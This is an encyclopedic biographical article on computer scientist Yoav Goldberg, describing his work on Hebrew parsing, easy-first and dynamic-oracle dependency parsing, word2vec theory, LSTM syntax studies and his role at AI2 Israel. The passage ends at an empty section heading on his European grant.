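# Yoav Goldberg: his career and research in natural language processing

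## Education and doctoral work on parsing Hebrew

Yoav Goldberg is an Israeli computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies programs that analyse or produce human language. He took his doctorate at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in 2011, then joined Google Research in New York as a research scientist. In February 2013, according to Goldberg's *Curriculum Vitae* (2017), he became a senior lecturer in computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Ramat Gan. He is now a professor there. Since 2019 he has also directed research at AI2 Israel, the Tel Aviv branch of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle that Paul Allen founded in 2014.

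Much of his early work concerns parsing, which means automatically working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Parsers represent that structure as either a dependency tree or a constituency tree. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", while "the" and "a" depend on their nouns. A constituency tree groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, until one phrase covers the whole sentence. To build a parser, researchers usually start from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked by hand. They train the parser on most of the sentences and test it on the rest.

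When Goldberg was a student, a program generally needed a parser before it could establish who did what to whom in a sentence. Today's large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs trained to predict words in text. They learn mostly from raw text, without hand-marked grammar.

### Degrees

Goldberg came to university after three years as a programmer and analyst in the technology unit of the Israeli army's intelligence corps. His Bar-Ilan University profile lists a bachelor's degree in 2005, a master's in 2007 and a doctorate in September 2011, all from Ben-Gurion University. His earliest listed paper on Hebrew, about finding noun phrases, appeared in 2006, while he was a master's student. Michael Elhadad supervised his doctorate and co-wrote most of his papers from those years. His thesis was *Automatic Syntactic Processing of Modern Hebrew* (2011).

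In the summer of 2010 he interned at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (USC/ISI), where he worked with Kevin Knight, David Chiang and Liang Huang on machine translation that uses syntax.

### Why Hebrew is hard to parse

In 2013, Goldberg and Elhadad published the most complete article on the Hebrew constituency parser, *Word Segmentation, Unknown-word Resolution, and Morphological Agreement in a Hebrew Parsing System*, in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. They begin by describing the language. Hebrew writers leave out most vowels in everyday text, so a single string of letters can stand for several unrelated words. One such string can mean "spoons", "coercions" or "ungratefulness", and has at least five other readings.

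Prefixes make written Hebrew more ambiguous. Writers always attach eight common function words, including "and", "the", "in" and "from", to the front of the next word. After "in", "like" and "to", the word "the" also disappears from the spelling, so the three letters bet, tsadi, lamed can mean "onion", "in shadow" or "in the shadow". A token (a stretch of letters between spaces) has an average of 2.7 possible analyses in Hebrew, compared with 1.4 in English.

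A program often cannot resolve such a case from the neighbouring words. In one three-token sentence, for example, the middle token can mean either "sky" or "that water", so the sentence can mean "I saw blue skies" or "I saw that blue water". If it continues with "broke from the well", only the second reading works, because the verb "broke" needs the "that". If it continues with "and went to sleep", only the first works. A program needs the structure of the whole sentence to divide the middle token correctly, but it needs the word boundaries to build that structure.

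Hebrew parsers also had little training data. The Hebrew treebank held 6,220 sentences from the newspaper *Ha'aretz*, compared with 49,208 in the standard English treebank. Because Hebrew inflection produces a great many word forms, a parser trained on so few sentences constantly encounters words it has not seen. In English, capital letters and the endings *-ed* and *-ing* give clues about unseen words, and they covered almost half of those in one test set. Hebrew has no capitals, and its word endings reveal little about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

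Goldberg and Elhadad measured how much each of these gaps lowers parsing accuracy. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds. An existing parser, retrained on Hebrew, scored about 90 when given the correct word divisions and parts of speech, and about 84 when given only the correct divisions. When an automatic segmenter supplied the divisions, as any real use would require, the parser scored about 77.

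### Dividing words and parsing in one step

The usual method at the time was a pipeline in which one program divided the tokens into words and a parser then analyzed the result. The parser could not correct the first program's errors. Reut Tsarfaty, then at the University of Amsterdam, had argued in 2006 that the two tasks should be done together. In 2007, Shay Cohen and Noah Smith built a system that combined the scores of two separately trained models. In 2008, Goldberg and Tsarfaty presented one model for both tasks in *A Single Generative Model for Joint Morphological Segmentation and Syntactic Parsing*.

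Their method uses a lattice, a network of points joined by arrows that lead from the start of the sentence to its end. Each arrow stands for one possible word and its part of speech. For the "onion" token, a single arrow labeled "onion, noun" spans the whole token. A second route goes through "in" and "shadow", and a third through "in", "the" and "shadow". Every complete path through the network is one way of dividing the sentence into words.

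The parser then searches for the most probable tree π given the lattice L:

π̂ = argmax P(π | L)

The parser uses CKY, a standard algorithm that fills a table with the phrases that could cover each stretch of the sentence, starting with the shortest stretches. These stretches ordinarily run between word positions, but in lattice parsing they run between points in the network, which is nearly the only change the algorithm needs. Because the chosen tree must follow exactly one path through the network, it also determines the word divisions.

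Goldberg and Tsarfaty treated all paths as equally likely beforehand, so that only the grammar could favour one division over another. They disagreed on this with Cohen and Smith, whose separate word-level model could conflict with the grammar and needed an extra setting to balance the two. On Cohen and Smith's own data, the single model scored 69.1, against 64.4 for the earlier system. Part of that margin came from a spell-checker's word list, which Goldberg and Tsarfaty used to discard impossible divisions; without it, their best score was 66.3. They also argued that a better grammar improves the word divisions, but the evidence for this is thinner. Richer grammars clearly improved the trees and the parts of speech, but changed the segmentation score by only about 0.2 points.

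Goldberg and Elhadad next used a much stronger grammar. In *Joint Hebrew Segmentation and Parsing using a PCFG-LA Lattice Parser* (2011), they adapted the Berkeley parser, which Slav Petrov and colleagues had released, to accept lattices. The Berkeley parser starts from the plain categories of a treebank, such as "noun phrase", splits each in two, merges the splits that do not help, and repeats the cycle five or six times. This finds distinctions that nobody marked, for instance between definite and indefinite noun phrases. The first results were disappointing because, with so many possible paths, the parser produced odd analyses. It had failed to learn the difference between finite verbs, infinitives and modals. Once Goldberg and Elhadad marked that difference in the training trees by hand, and marked subjects too, the joint parser reached 79.9, against 77.3 for a pipeline with the same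 grammar and lexicon and about 74 for the best earlier system. The joint parser took only slightly longer, at 175 seconds for 483 sentences against 151 for the pipeline's parser.

### An outside lexicon, and agreement as a filter

A larger treebank would have helped with unknown words, but marking sentences by hand is slow. Goldberg and Elhadad turned to an existing dictionary-based analyser with roughly 25,000 base words and more than 560,000 inflected forms. Its labels did not match the treebank's. The treebank labels a word by its function in the sentence, while the dictionary labels it by what it is in general, and no simple table converts between them.

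The 2013 system bridges the two with probabilities. For a word *w* that never occurs in the treebank, the probability of a treebank label *t* is a sum over the dictionary labels *s*:

P(t | w) = Σ P(s | w) · P(t | s)

The first factor is the likelihood of each dictionary label for the word, which Goldberg and Elhadad estimated from about 70 million words of unmarked Hebrew text. The second is the rate at which a dictionary label corresponds to a treebank label. For a rare word that occurs *c* times in the treebank, the system mixes both kinds of evidence:

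P(t | w) = (c · P_treebank + P_lexicon) / (1 + c)

If a word appears once in the treebank, the two sources get equal weight, and if it appears nine times, the treebank gets nine tenths of the weight. The lexicon raised the pipeline's score on the development set (the sentences set aside for tuning) from about 76.0 to 78.8. Parsing over the lattice raised it further to 80.9.

The complete system scored 76.95 on the final test set, the best published result for Hebrew constituency parsing at the time. Goldberg and Elhadad give no pipeline score for that set, and their 2011 comparison tested on sentences 1 to 483 of the treebank, the same sentences they used as the development set in 2013. The evidence that joint parsing beats the pipeline by two to three points therefore comes from a single set of 483 newspaper sentences. The gain appeared there under several different settings, which makes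 it believable, but its exact size on other text is uncertain.

The last component deals with agreement. Hebrew adjectives match their nouns in gender and number, and verbs match their subjects. In the Hebrew for "wife of the man who ate the apple", the feminine form of "ate" shows that the wife ate it, whereas the English is ambiguous. The Berkeley grammar had not learned agreement. Marking gender and number on the parts of speech in the training trees slightly lowered accuracy. Marking them on whole phrases lowered it much more, because each of the finer categories then had too few examples to learn from. When Goldberg and Elhadad let related categories share some of their probability, accuracy returned to its earlier level, but the grammar again failed to capture agreement, because sharing probability blurs the absolute distinction between words that agree and words that don't.

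Goldberg and Elhadad left agreement out of the grammar and checked it separately. The parser produces its 100 most probable trees, a short set of hand-written rules passes gender and number up each tree, and the system returns the first tree without an agreement clash. If all 100 contain a clash, it returns the most probable one.

The filter worked, but it raised the parser's score by only 0.1 points on the development set and less on the test set. Goldberg and Elhadad traced the small gain to how few of the parser's many mistakes involved gender. Only 34 of the 2,238 places where their rules could check gender contained a violation. They suggested that the filter would be more useful for programs that generate Hebrew, such as translation systems.

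The lattice was also useful for languages other than Hebrew. In 2011 Goldberg, Shu Cai and David Chiang, one of his hosts at USC/ISI, used it to recover elements of English and Chinese sentences that are grammatically required but unwritten. Spence Green and Christopher Manning got promising results with it on Arabic, although their best Arabic score came from a pipeline.

### The easy-first parser

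During the same years Goldberg and Elhadad developed a dependency parser, first tested on English. Two designs dominated the field. MALT, a parser by Joakim Nivre and colleagues, reads a sentence from left to right and is greedy, meaning it builds the tree one decision at a time and never revises a decision. It is fast, but each decision can use only the next two or three words to the right. MST, by Ryan McDonald and colleagues, searches all possible trees for the one with the highest total score. This avoids early commitment, but parsing is slower and the scores consider only one link at a time, or a pair of links in a later version.

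In *An Efficient Algorithm for Easy-First Non-Directional Dependency Parsing*, Goldberg and Elhadad (2010) kept the greedy method but dropped the fixed order. They took the idea from treebank annotators, who jump back and forth within a sentence, link the obvious neighbours first, and leave the difficult cases until much of the tree is in place.

The algorithm starts with a list of all the words in the sentence. It has two actions, each of which applies to two neighbours on the list. *AttachRight* makes the left neighbour depend on the right one, and *AttachLeft* makes the right neighbour depend on the left one. The algorithm then removes the dependent word from the list, and that word keeps any dependents it already has. At every step, the algorithm scores both actions at every position and performs the highest-scoring one. The last word remaining is the root of the tree.

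Goldberg and Elhadad illustrate this with the sentence "a brown fox jumped with joy":

| Step | Words on the list | Action with the highest score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, brown, fox, jumped, with, joy | "brown" depends on "fox" | 403 |
| 2 | a, fox, jumped, with, joy | "a" depends on "fox" | 314 |
| 3 | fox, jumped, with, joy | "fox" depends on "jumped" | 270 |
| 4 | jumped, with, joy | "joy" depends on "with" | 186 |
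| 5 | jumped, with | "with" depends on "jumped" | 430 |

The parser gives a correct link a low score while other links still have to be made first. Making "with" depend on "jumped" is correct, but it scores −152 at the first step and stays below −140 through the fourth. If the parser made that link early, "with" would leave the list and "joy" could no longer attach to it. Once "with joy" is complete and the verb has its subject, the score rises to 430. Similarly, the score of the link from "fox" to "jumped" rises from −47 to 0 once "brown" is attached, and to 270 once "a" is.

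Treebanks show which links are correct but not the order in which to make them, so the parser has to learn the order. Each score is a weighted sum, w · φ, where φ lists features of the two neighbours and of the two structures on either side of them: word forms, parts of speech, length, and the outermost dependents already attached. In training, the parser works through sentences whose trees are known. An action is valid if its link occurs in the hand-marked tree and the dependent word has already collected all its own dependents. When the highest-scoring action is invalid, the procedure lowers the weights of that action's features, raises those of the best valid action, and tries again until a valid one comes out on top. Any valid action will do, which leaves the parser free to settle on its own order from easy to hard. (The procedure that tells a parser during training which next decision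 is correct is a training oracle, a subject Goldberg pursued further at Google.)

Rescoring every position at each step would take time proportional to n² for a sentence of n words. But a new link changes the features only in a window of about six positions around it, so the parser can reuse the other scores. If it stores the scores in a heap, a data structure that yields the largest item in log n time, the total time is O(n log n). In practice, Goldberg and Elhadad didn't use a heap. Computing features takes up most of the time and grows only in proportion to n, so a plain search for the highest score ran faster on real sentences. Their program parsed about 40 sentences a second on a MacBook.

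On the standard English test, newspaper text from the *Wall Street Journal*, the easy-first parser attached 89.70% of words correctly, compared with 88.36% for MALT and 90.05% for MST. It parsed 37.50% of sentences without any errors, compared with 34.14% for MALT and 34.64% for MST. Its errors were therefore concentrated in fewer sentences than MST's. Goldberg and Elhadad explain that a greedy parser that makes one error tends to make more in the same sentence, and that their parser often avoided the first error by starting with the easy links.

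The order can also cause mistakes, because a word must collect all its dependents before it can attach to anything. In "I saw the boy who ate the pizza with my eyes", the parser has to decide whether "with my eyes" belongs to the pizza while "saw" is still out of range. Many of its mistakes with prepositions were of this type, and MST made fewer of them.

Goldberg and Elhadad expected the method to suit languages with rich word forms, and tested it on Hebrew the same year. In *Easy First Dependency Parsing of Modern Hebrew* (2010), they added features that record whether a noun and a nearby adjective agree in gender and number. With automatic word divisions, these features raised accuracy from 75.5% to 76.2%, close to the 76.4% of the more elaborate version of MST. General-purpose word-form features had lowered MST's score by nearly two points in the same setting. The gain from agreement,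 measured only on development sentences, was somewhat larger than the gain it later gave as a filter. Goldberg and Elhadad were still using a pipeline, and errors from its earlier stages again lowered accuracy by more than agreement raised it. With hand-corrected divisions and parts of speech, the parser reached 84.2%, eight points higher. They named joint processing as the main task ahead for Hebrew dependency parsing.

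### Hebrew processing since then

Goldberg released both parsers. NLPH, a project that catalogues Hebrew language resources, lists them along with the dependency treebank he made for the thesis. Others built on the material. The *Syntactically processed verion of the Ben Yehuda Project corpus, V.0.9*, a parsed collection of Hebrew literature, uses an easy-first parser and follows the thesis's annotation guidelines.

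The scores are now dated, since neural language models have replaced hand-designed features and treebank grammars. According to *HalleluBERT* (2025), the first Modern Hebrew model built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, appeared in 2022. Parsers now start from such models. DictaBERT-Parse, presented in *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024), set new records on most measures of Hebrew dependency parsing and takes about two milliseconds per example.

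Many applications no longer use a separate parser. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) further trained three existing open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Hebrew. The resulting models translate and summarise Hebrew directly, and they can restore missing vowel marks. Scarcity remains a problem, since Hebrew makes up only a tiny part of the text used to train the leading open models. About half a percent of Dicta-LM 3.0's Hebrew training data still comes from dictionaries, hand-annotated dependency trees and other labelled material, rewritten as explanations in ordinary prose.

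## From Google Research to Bar-Ilan: parser training, word vectors and neural networks

According to his CV, Goldberg won a Fulbright postdoctoral fellowship in 2011 but declined it to join Google Research. He moved to Bar-Ilan in 2013 and was still a senior lecturer there in April 2017. He had become a professor by the time Intel gave Bar-Ilan's language-processing laboratory about 1.5 million shekels for three years of joint research, according to a report on the grant by Hayadan, an Israeli science news site. The report also quotes him on his work at the Allen Institute.

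### One annotation scheme for several languages

Treebanks for different languages often followed different conventions. In "cats and dogs", for example, one treebank might link "dogs" to "cats" while another linked both nouns to "and". A parser trained on the first and tested on the second loses points for analyses that are correct under the convention it learned. Ryan McDonald and colleagues encountered this problem in 2011, when they trained parsers on one language and tested them on another. Danish was the worst training language for Swedish, although the two languages are closely related.

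*Universal Dependency Annotation for Multilingual Parsing* (McDonald, Nivre and colleagues, 2013) released treebanks for German, English, Swedish, Spanish, French and Korean that share a single scheme. Goldberg was one of its thirteen authors. The team started from the Stanford dependencies, a set of grammatical relations designed for English. A program converted existing English and Swedish treebanks, and annotators labeled the other four languages by hand. The annotators could add labels for constructions that English lacks, so the team later merged labels with the same function. For example, the German label for compound adjectives, the Korean label for compound verbs and the English label for compound nouns were merged into a single label for any modifier inside a compound.

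The team then trained a parser on each language and ran it on the others, using parts of speech and tree structure but no words. For each Germanic or Romance language, the best foreign training language now came from the same group. Accuracy on Swedish rose from 58.3% in a 2011 study to 70.6% on the same test sentences, which suggests that the earlier study underestimated how well parsers transfer between languages. Transfer to and from Korean worked poorly.

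This scheme was a forerunner of Universal Dependencies, an international project that maintains a common standard for treebanks. In *Universal Dependencies*, Hajič (2017) dates the Google treebank's release to August 2013 and the new project's first meeting, organised by Joakim Nivre, to April 2014. The project released ten treebanks in January 2015 and had 70 by March 2017. McDonald and colleagues had called their scheme preliminary and suggested that function words, such as prepositions, should consistently depend on content words, a rule that Universal Dependencies adopted.

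### Training a parser on its own mistakes

Goldberg's main parsing work of these years was with Nivre, whose MALT parser had been one of the easy-first parser's two rivals. Greedy parsers tend to follow one mistake with others. In *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, Goldberg and Nivre (2012) trace part of this problem to training. The usual training oracle converts each hand-marked tree into one fixed sequence of actions, and the parser learns only from the situations along that sequence, which contains no mistakes. Once the parser makes a mistake in real use, it reaches situations that never came up in training.

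They worked with a parsing method called arc-eager, which Nivre had introduced in 2003. The parser reads the sentence from left to right and keeps unfinished words on a stack, a pile of which it can use only the top word. It has four actions:

- *Shift* puts the next word on the stack.
- *Left-Arc* makes the top word depend on the next word and removes the top word from the stack.
- *Right-Arc* makes the next word depend on the top word and puts the next word on the stack.
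- *Reduce* removes the top word, but only if that word already depends on another.

Their example is "He wrote her a letter." After three correct actions, "wrote" is on top of the stack and "her" comes next. The parser should use *Right-Arc* to make "her" depend on "wrote". Suppose that it uses *Shift* instead. "Her" now sits on top of "wrote", and the parser can no longer link the two. The older, static oracle and the new dynamic oracle continue differently from there:

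| Action after the mistake | Static oracle | Dynamic oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | put "a" on the stack | put "a" on the stack |
| 2 | "a" depends on "letter" | "a" depends on "letter" |
| 3 | put "letter" on the stack | "her" depends on "letter" |
| 4 | put the full stop on the stack | "letter" depends on "wrote" |
| 5 | none | remove "letter" from the stack |
| 6 | none | the full stop depends on "wrote" |
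| Correct links missing at the end | 3 | 1 |

The third action on the right makes a wrong link, but this does no further harm because "her" has already lost its correct link. The action also removes "her" from the stack, so the parser can reach "wrote" again.

Goldberg and Nivre define the cost of an action *t* as the number of correct links that it puts out of reach:

cost(t) = (fewest links missing from any tree still reachable after t) − (fewest links missing from any tree reachable before t)

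The dynamic oracle returns every action whose cost is zero. There is always at least one, because some action must lead to the best tree the parser can still build. The cost is quick to compute in the arc-eager system, even though a parser can build a great many trees from any one point. If the parser can still make each link in a tree separately, it can also make all of them together, so the oracle only has to count individual links. The cost of *Shift*, for instance, is the number of correct links the parser could still have made between the next word and the words on the stack.

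Training adjusts the parser's weights whenever it predicts an action with a cost above zero. For the first two passes through the treebank, the parser always continues with a zero-cost action. From the third pass on, it follows its own prediction 90% of the time, even when that prediction is wrong, so it learns how to continue after a mistake.

On the standard *Wall Street Journal* test, this raised labelled accuracy (the share of words with both the right head and the right type of link) from 87.69% to 88.72%. Across ten languages the average gain was 1.5 points. Greek improved most, from 70.94% to 73.83%, while Hungarian and Turkish barely changed. Goldberg and Nivre also tested a version that allowed any correct sequence of actions but never let the parser continue from an error during training. Its average gain over the ten languages was only about 0.1 points, so nearly all the benefit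 came from training the parser to continue after mistakes.

The following year, Goldberg and Nivre, in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, turned this into a general method and corrected two of the cost formulas. They also derived dynamic oracles for the easy-first parser and for a third design, the hybrid system. They averaged each result over five training runs. The arc-eager parser's labelled accuracy in English rose from 84.93% to 87.69%, and this time Hungarian and Turkish improved as well. The share of words that the easy-first parser attached to the right head rose by about half a point on average, roughly half the arc-eager gain. Its original oracle already accepted any correct order, but gave no guidance once the correct tree was out of reach. A few combinations of parser and language, such as the hybrid parser on Catalan, lost a fraction of a point.

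Parsers that search among many alternatives were slower than greedy ones, but Goldberg and Nivre estimated that they were still 2 to 3 points more accurate. Dynamic oracles change only the training, so a greedy parser trained with them runs as fast as before. Speed mattered for projects such as *Syntactic-Ngrams over Time from a Very Large Corpus of English Books* (2013), in which Goldberg and Jon Orwant counted fragments of dependency trees in 3.5 million books.

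Goldberg and Nivre describe their procedure as close to DAgger, a 2011 method in which a program learns from an expert's choices in the states its own actions lead to. The dynamic oracle provided such an expert for parsing, which had lacked one. It did not yet cover arc-standard, another popular parsing system, in which two links may each be possible separately but not together. Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta (2014) solved that case in *A tabular method for dynamic oracles in transition-based parsing*.

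Training on mistakes also made it useful to let a parser repair them. In *A non-monotonic Arc-Eager transition system for dependency parsing* (2013), Honnibal, Goldberg and Johnson allowed later actions to revise earlier ones. This improved accuracy on English, as long as the training data included errors to repair. Matthew Honnibal later created spaCy, a widely used open-source language-processing library. Its parser uses a system of this kind and learns by following its own predictions.

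### What word2vec computes

At Bar-Ilan, Goldberg and his student Omer Levy studied word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in many NLP programs. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns such vectors from raw text. It quickly became popular, although nobody had worked out what quantity it was optimising.

Researchers had long built word vectors by counting. They made a large table with a row for each word and a column for each context (a word that occurs nearby), and filled the cells with a measure of association. A common choice was pointwise mutual information (PMI):

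PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

The fraction compares how often word *w* and context *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose a text yields 1,000,000 word-context pairs, *w* occurs in 1,000 of them and *c* in 2,000, and the two occur together in 20. Chance would produce 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 joint occurrences. The actual number is ten times that, so the PMI is ln 10, or about 2.30.

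Word2vec's skip-gram method with negative sampling learns vectors without counting pairs or calculating PMI. It starts by giving each word and each context a vector of random numbers. For each word-context pair in the text, it adjusts the two vectors to increase their product w · c (the numbers multiplied position by position, then added up). It also draws *k* random contexts for the same word and adjusts the vectors to decrease those products.

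In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the two approaches are closely related. Let #(w, c) be the number of times a pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the totals for the word and the context, and |D| the number of all pairs. The part of word2vec's objective that concerns one pair is

#(w, c) · log σ(w · c) + k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · log σ(−w · c)

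where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The first term stands for the real occurrences of the pair and the second for the expected random ones. Levy and Goldberg set the derivative to zero and found the maximum at

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example above with k = 5, the pair occurs 20 times in the text and about 5 × 2 = 10 times among the random samples. The ratio is 2, so the ideal product is ln 2, about 0.69, which is also ln 10 − ln 5. Splitting a table into two smaller ones whose product restores it is called factorisation. Word2vec thus factorises the old PMI table, with log *k* subtracted from every entry, without building it.

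The result is exact only if every product can take its ideal value independently of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the proof therefore assumes vectors at least as long as the list of words or contexts. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments on Wikipedia, that list had 189,533 entries, while the vectors had at most 1,000 numbers. With short vectors, word2vec can only approximate the table, and it approximates frequent pairs more closely because errors on them count more in training. The formula also assumes that the program draws random contexts in proportion to their frequency. Mikolov and colleagues had raised the frequencies to the power 3/4, which requires the same change inside the PMI. For a pair that never occurs, the ideal value is minus infinity, which no actual vectors can reach.

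Levy and Goldberg tested a count-based table that kept PMI − log *k* where it was positive and put zero everywhere else. They also compressed this table into short vectors with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that treats all cells as equally important. On two word-similarity tests, the compressed vectors correlated slightly better with human ratings than word2vec's did (0.691 against 0.666, and 0.735 against 0.716). Word2vec was clearly better at grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", answering 62.7% correctly against 46.6% for the best count-based method. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec's closer fit to frequent pairs explained this, since such questions depend on very common words like "the" and "had".

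NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, has published its reviews, in which the reviewers disagreed somewhat about its importance. One called the link between two apparently unrelated methods an important result. Another found it unsurprising and suggested that a larger *k* might help mainly by giving word2vec a better sample of random contexts. Levy and Goldberg replied that, with *k* fixed at 1, extra passes over the text had made almost no difference compared with changing *k*. They conceded that the new table was an incremental contribution and said it was meant to make comparisons fair.

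Marco Baroni and colleagues reported in 2014 that word2vec's vectors vastly outperformed count-based ones. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan revisited this comparison in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015) and concluded that much of the advantage came from design choices and tuned settings. One such setting is the 3/4 power, which researchers can also apply to a count-based table. With comparable settings, Levy and colleagues found mostly small or local differences between the methods, and none was best overall. Goldberg's staff page at Bar-Ilan University lists "buzz-busting" as a keyword for a related paper with Levy on analogies.

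Goldberg's parsing work also gave him another way to define a word's context. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2014), Levy and Goldberg used the words linked to each word in a dependency tree instead of its neighbouring words. This changed the words closest to "Hogwarts" from others in the Harry Potter books, such as "Dumbledore", to names of other schools, such as "Sunnydale".

### Parsers without hand-designed features

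Goldberg's earlier parsers relied on hand-designed features. In *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016), Eliyahu Kiperwasser and Goldberg let a neural network learn the features. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers that acts as its memory. Their parser ran one LSTM forwards through the sentence and another backwards, then joined the two outputs at each word into a vector that reflected the word and the whole sentence around it.

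The simplest greedy version based each decision on four of these vectors, for the top three words on the stack and the next word in the sentence. A small network scored the possible actions. Training adjusted this network and both LSTMs together, using a dynamic oracle that let the parser learn from its errors. The greedy parser attached 93.9% of words correctly on the standard English test when it used a few more vectors per decision and word vectors learned in advance from raw text. Kiperwasser and Goldberg built a second parser that used the same kind of vectors to search for the best complete tree. Timothy Dozat and Christopher Manning developed that design into a more accurate parser, which became a standard model in the field.

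Dynamic oracles also helped other neural parsers. In *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser* (2016), Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues added one to a parser that represents its stack with an LSTM, and its accuracy improved.

### Testing whether LSTMs learn grammar

An LSTM has no built-in representation of syntax trees, and its vectors do not show what it has learned. Goldberg told Hayadan that he wanted to understand which kinds of network suit language, and how and what they learn. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), he, Tal Linzen and Emmanuel Dupoux tested whether LSTMs could learn one grammatical rule.

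In English, a verb agrees in number with its subject, however many words separate them. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen and his co-authors call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. They collected sentences from Wikipedia, used a parser to find the subjects and verbs, and gave an LSTM the words before each verb. It had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

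The LSTM was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but that figure overstates its ability, because the nearest noun gives the right answer in most sentences. Errors increased with the number of attractors, reaching 17.6% when there were four. A network that always followed the nearest noun would have failed nearly all of those cases, so the LSTM had learned something about structure.

Linzen and his co-authors also trained an LSTM as a language model, with no special training on verbs, and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Its error rate was 6.78%, about eight times that of the small network trained directly on the task, and it did much worse on sentences with attractors. A far larger language model from Google did better, but still not as well as the small network. They concluded that language models did not learn this kind of grammar adequately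 from next-word prediction alone.

That conclusion did not last. In 2018, Kristina Gulordava, Linzen and colleagues got much better results from a carefully tuned LSTM language model. In 2019, Goldberg tried similar sentences on BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on raw text, and it made few errors even with several attractors. BERT also uses the words after the verb, so its results are not exactly comparable with those of the LSTMs.

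Goldberg also helped develop a more general way of examining networks, now called probing. In an early example, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2017), Yossi Adi, Goldberg and colleagues trained small classifiers on sentence vectors produced by different methods to recover facts such as the sentence's length or which of two words came first.

### DyNet, the primer and the book

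A neural network for language often needs a different calculation for each sentence, because sentences vary in length and their parse trees vary in shape. With several popular toolkits of the time, programmers had to define the whole calculation in advance. Goldberg helped develop DyNet, a toolkit that builds a new calculation for every example, so programmers can use ordinary loops and conditions. According to his CV, more than 50 research publications had used DyNet by April 2017. In 2016, he taught a tutorial on practical neural networks at a major NLP conference with Graham Neubig and Chris Dyer, two of DyNet's other developers.

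Many NLP researchers had to learn these methods quickly, and Goldberg wrote *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* for them. He submitted it to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in September 2015, and it appeared there in November 2016. The 75-page paper explains how to turn words into vectors, how the main types of network work, and how to train them. He expanded it into a book of about 300 pages, *Neural Network Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2017). According to the author's note at the bookseller Abbey's, neural networks had been a main interest of his for only about two years by then.

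### What large language models replaced

The book appeared in April 2017, two months before researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language processing, so the book's chapters on recurrent networks cover an older generation of systems. Its explanations of vectors and training still apply. PyTorch, which also builds the calculation as the program runs, has largely replaced DyNet.

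Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverside or a lender. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains that in models such as BERT, a word usually has more than one vector, depending on its context. Programs that interpret text now mostly use these context-dependent vectors, but word2vec remains useful where computing power is limited or researchers want to study word associations in a particular collection of texts.

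Most applications no longer use parsers either, but linguists who need explicit trees still do, and developers still train and test parsers on Universal Dependencies treebanks.

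## AI2 Israel and the European grant for searching text

On 1 May 2019, Goldberg began a five-year project with a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. On 20 May, Ai2 announced that he would lead its first branch outside the United States. Much of the work on the project and at the branch was about extracting facts from large collections of text.

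### The Tel Aviv branch

Ai2 committed NIS 30 million ($8.4 million) to the new branch, according to Orbach's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence to Open Israeli Branch* (2019). Ai2's *2019 Year in Review* (2019) names three colleagues who joined Goldberg there: Jonathan Berant of Tel Aviv University, who worked on question answering; Reut Tsarfaty, who had built the joint Hebrew parser with Goldberg in 2008; and Ron Yachini, who became chief operating officer.

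The branch had three lines of research. The first was information extraction, which turns facts stated in text into structured records that people can search and count. The second concerned complex questions whose answers lie in several sources. The third dealt with what writers leave out because readers can infer it. In "we bought the car, but the engine was faulty", for example, readers infer that the engine is part of the car.

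It is unclear whether the branch still operates in its original form. AI2 Israel's staff page lists Goldberg as research director and Yachini as chief operating officer, but the newest papers on the page date from 2023. Berant and Tsarfaty are no longer listed there, and Berant's homepage lists him as on leave at Google. Goldberg's homepage still lists his Ai2 post, but he rarely updates the page.

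The latest dated evidence is from 2025. In August, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) thanked Yachini "of AI2 Israel" for his help with *MoNaCo*, a test of question answering. In October, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, listed Goldberg under both research and management at Ai2. Three people from the branch's staff list worked with him on the same part of the project.

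According to GeekWire, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, both left in 2026, and Peter Clark, a founding member, took over in the interim. The chair of the board said that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded, but neither the article nor Ai2's *About us* page mentions Israel. Ai2 does not appear to have announced a closure or a successor to Goldberg, so he probably still holds the post, but nothing from 2026 confirms it.

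### What the European grant was for

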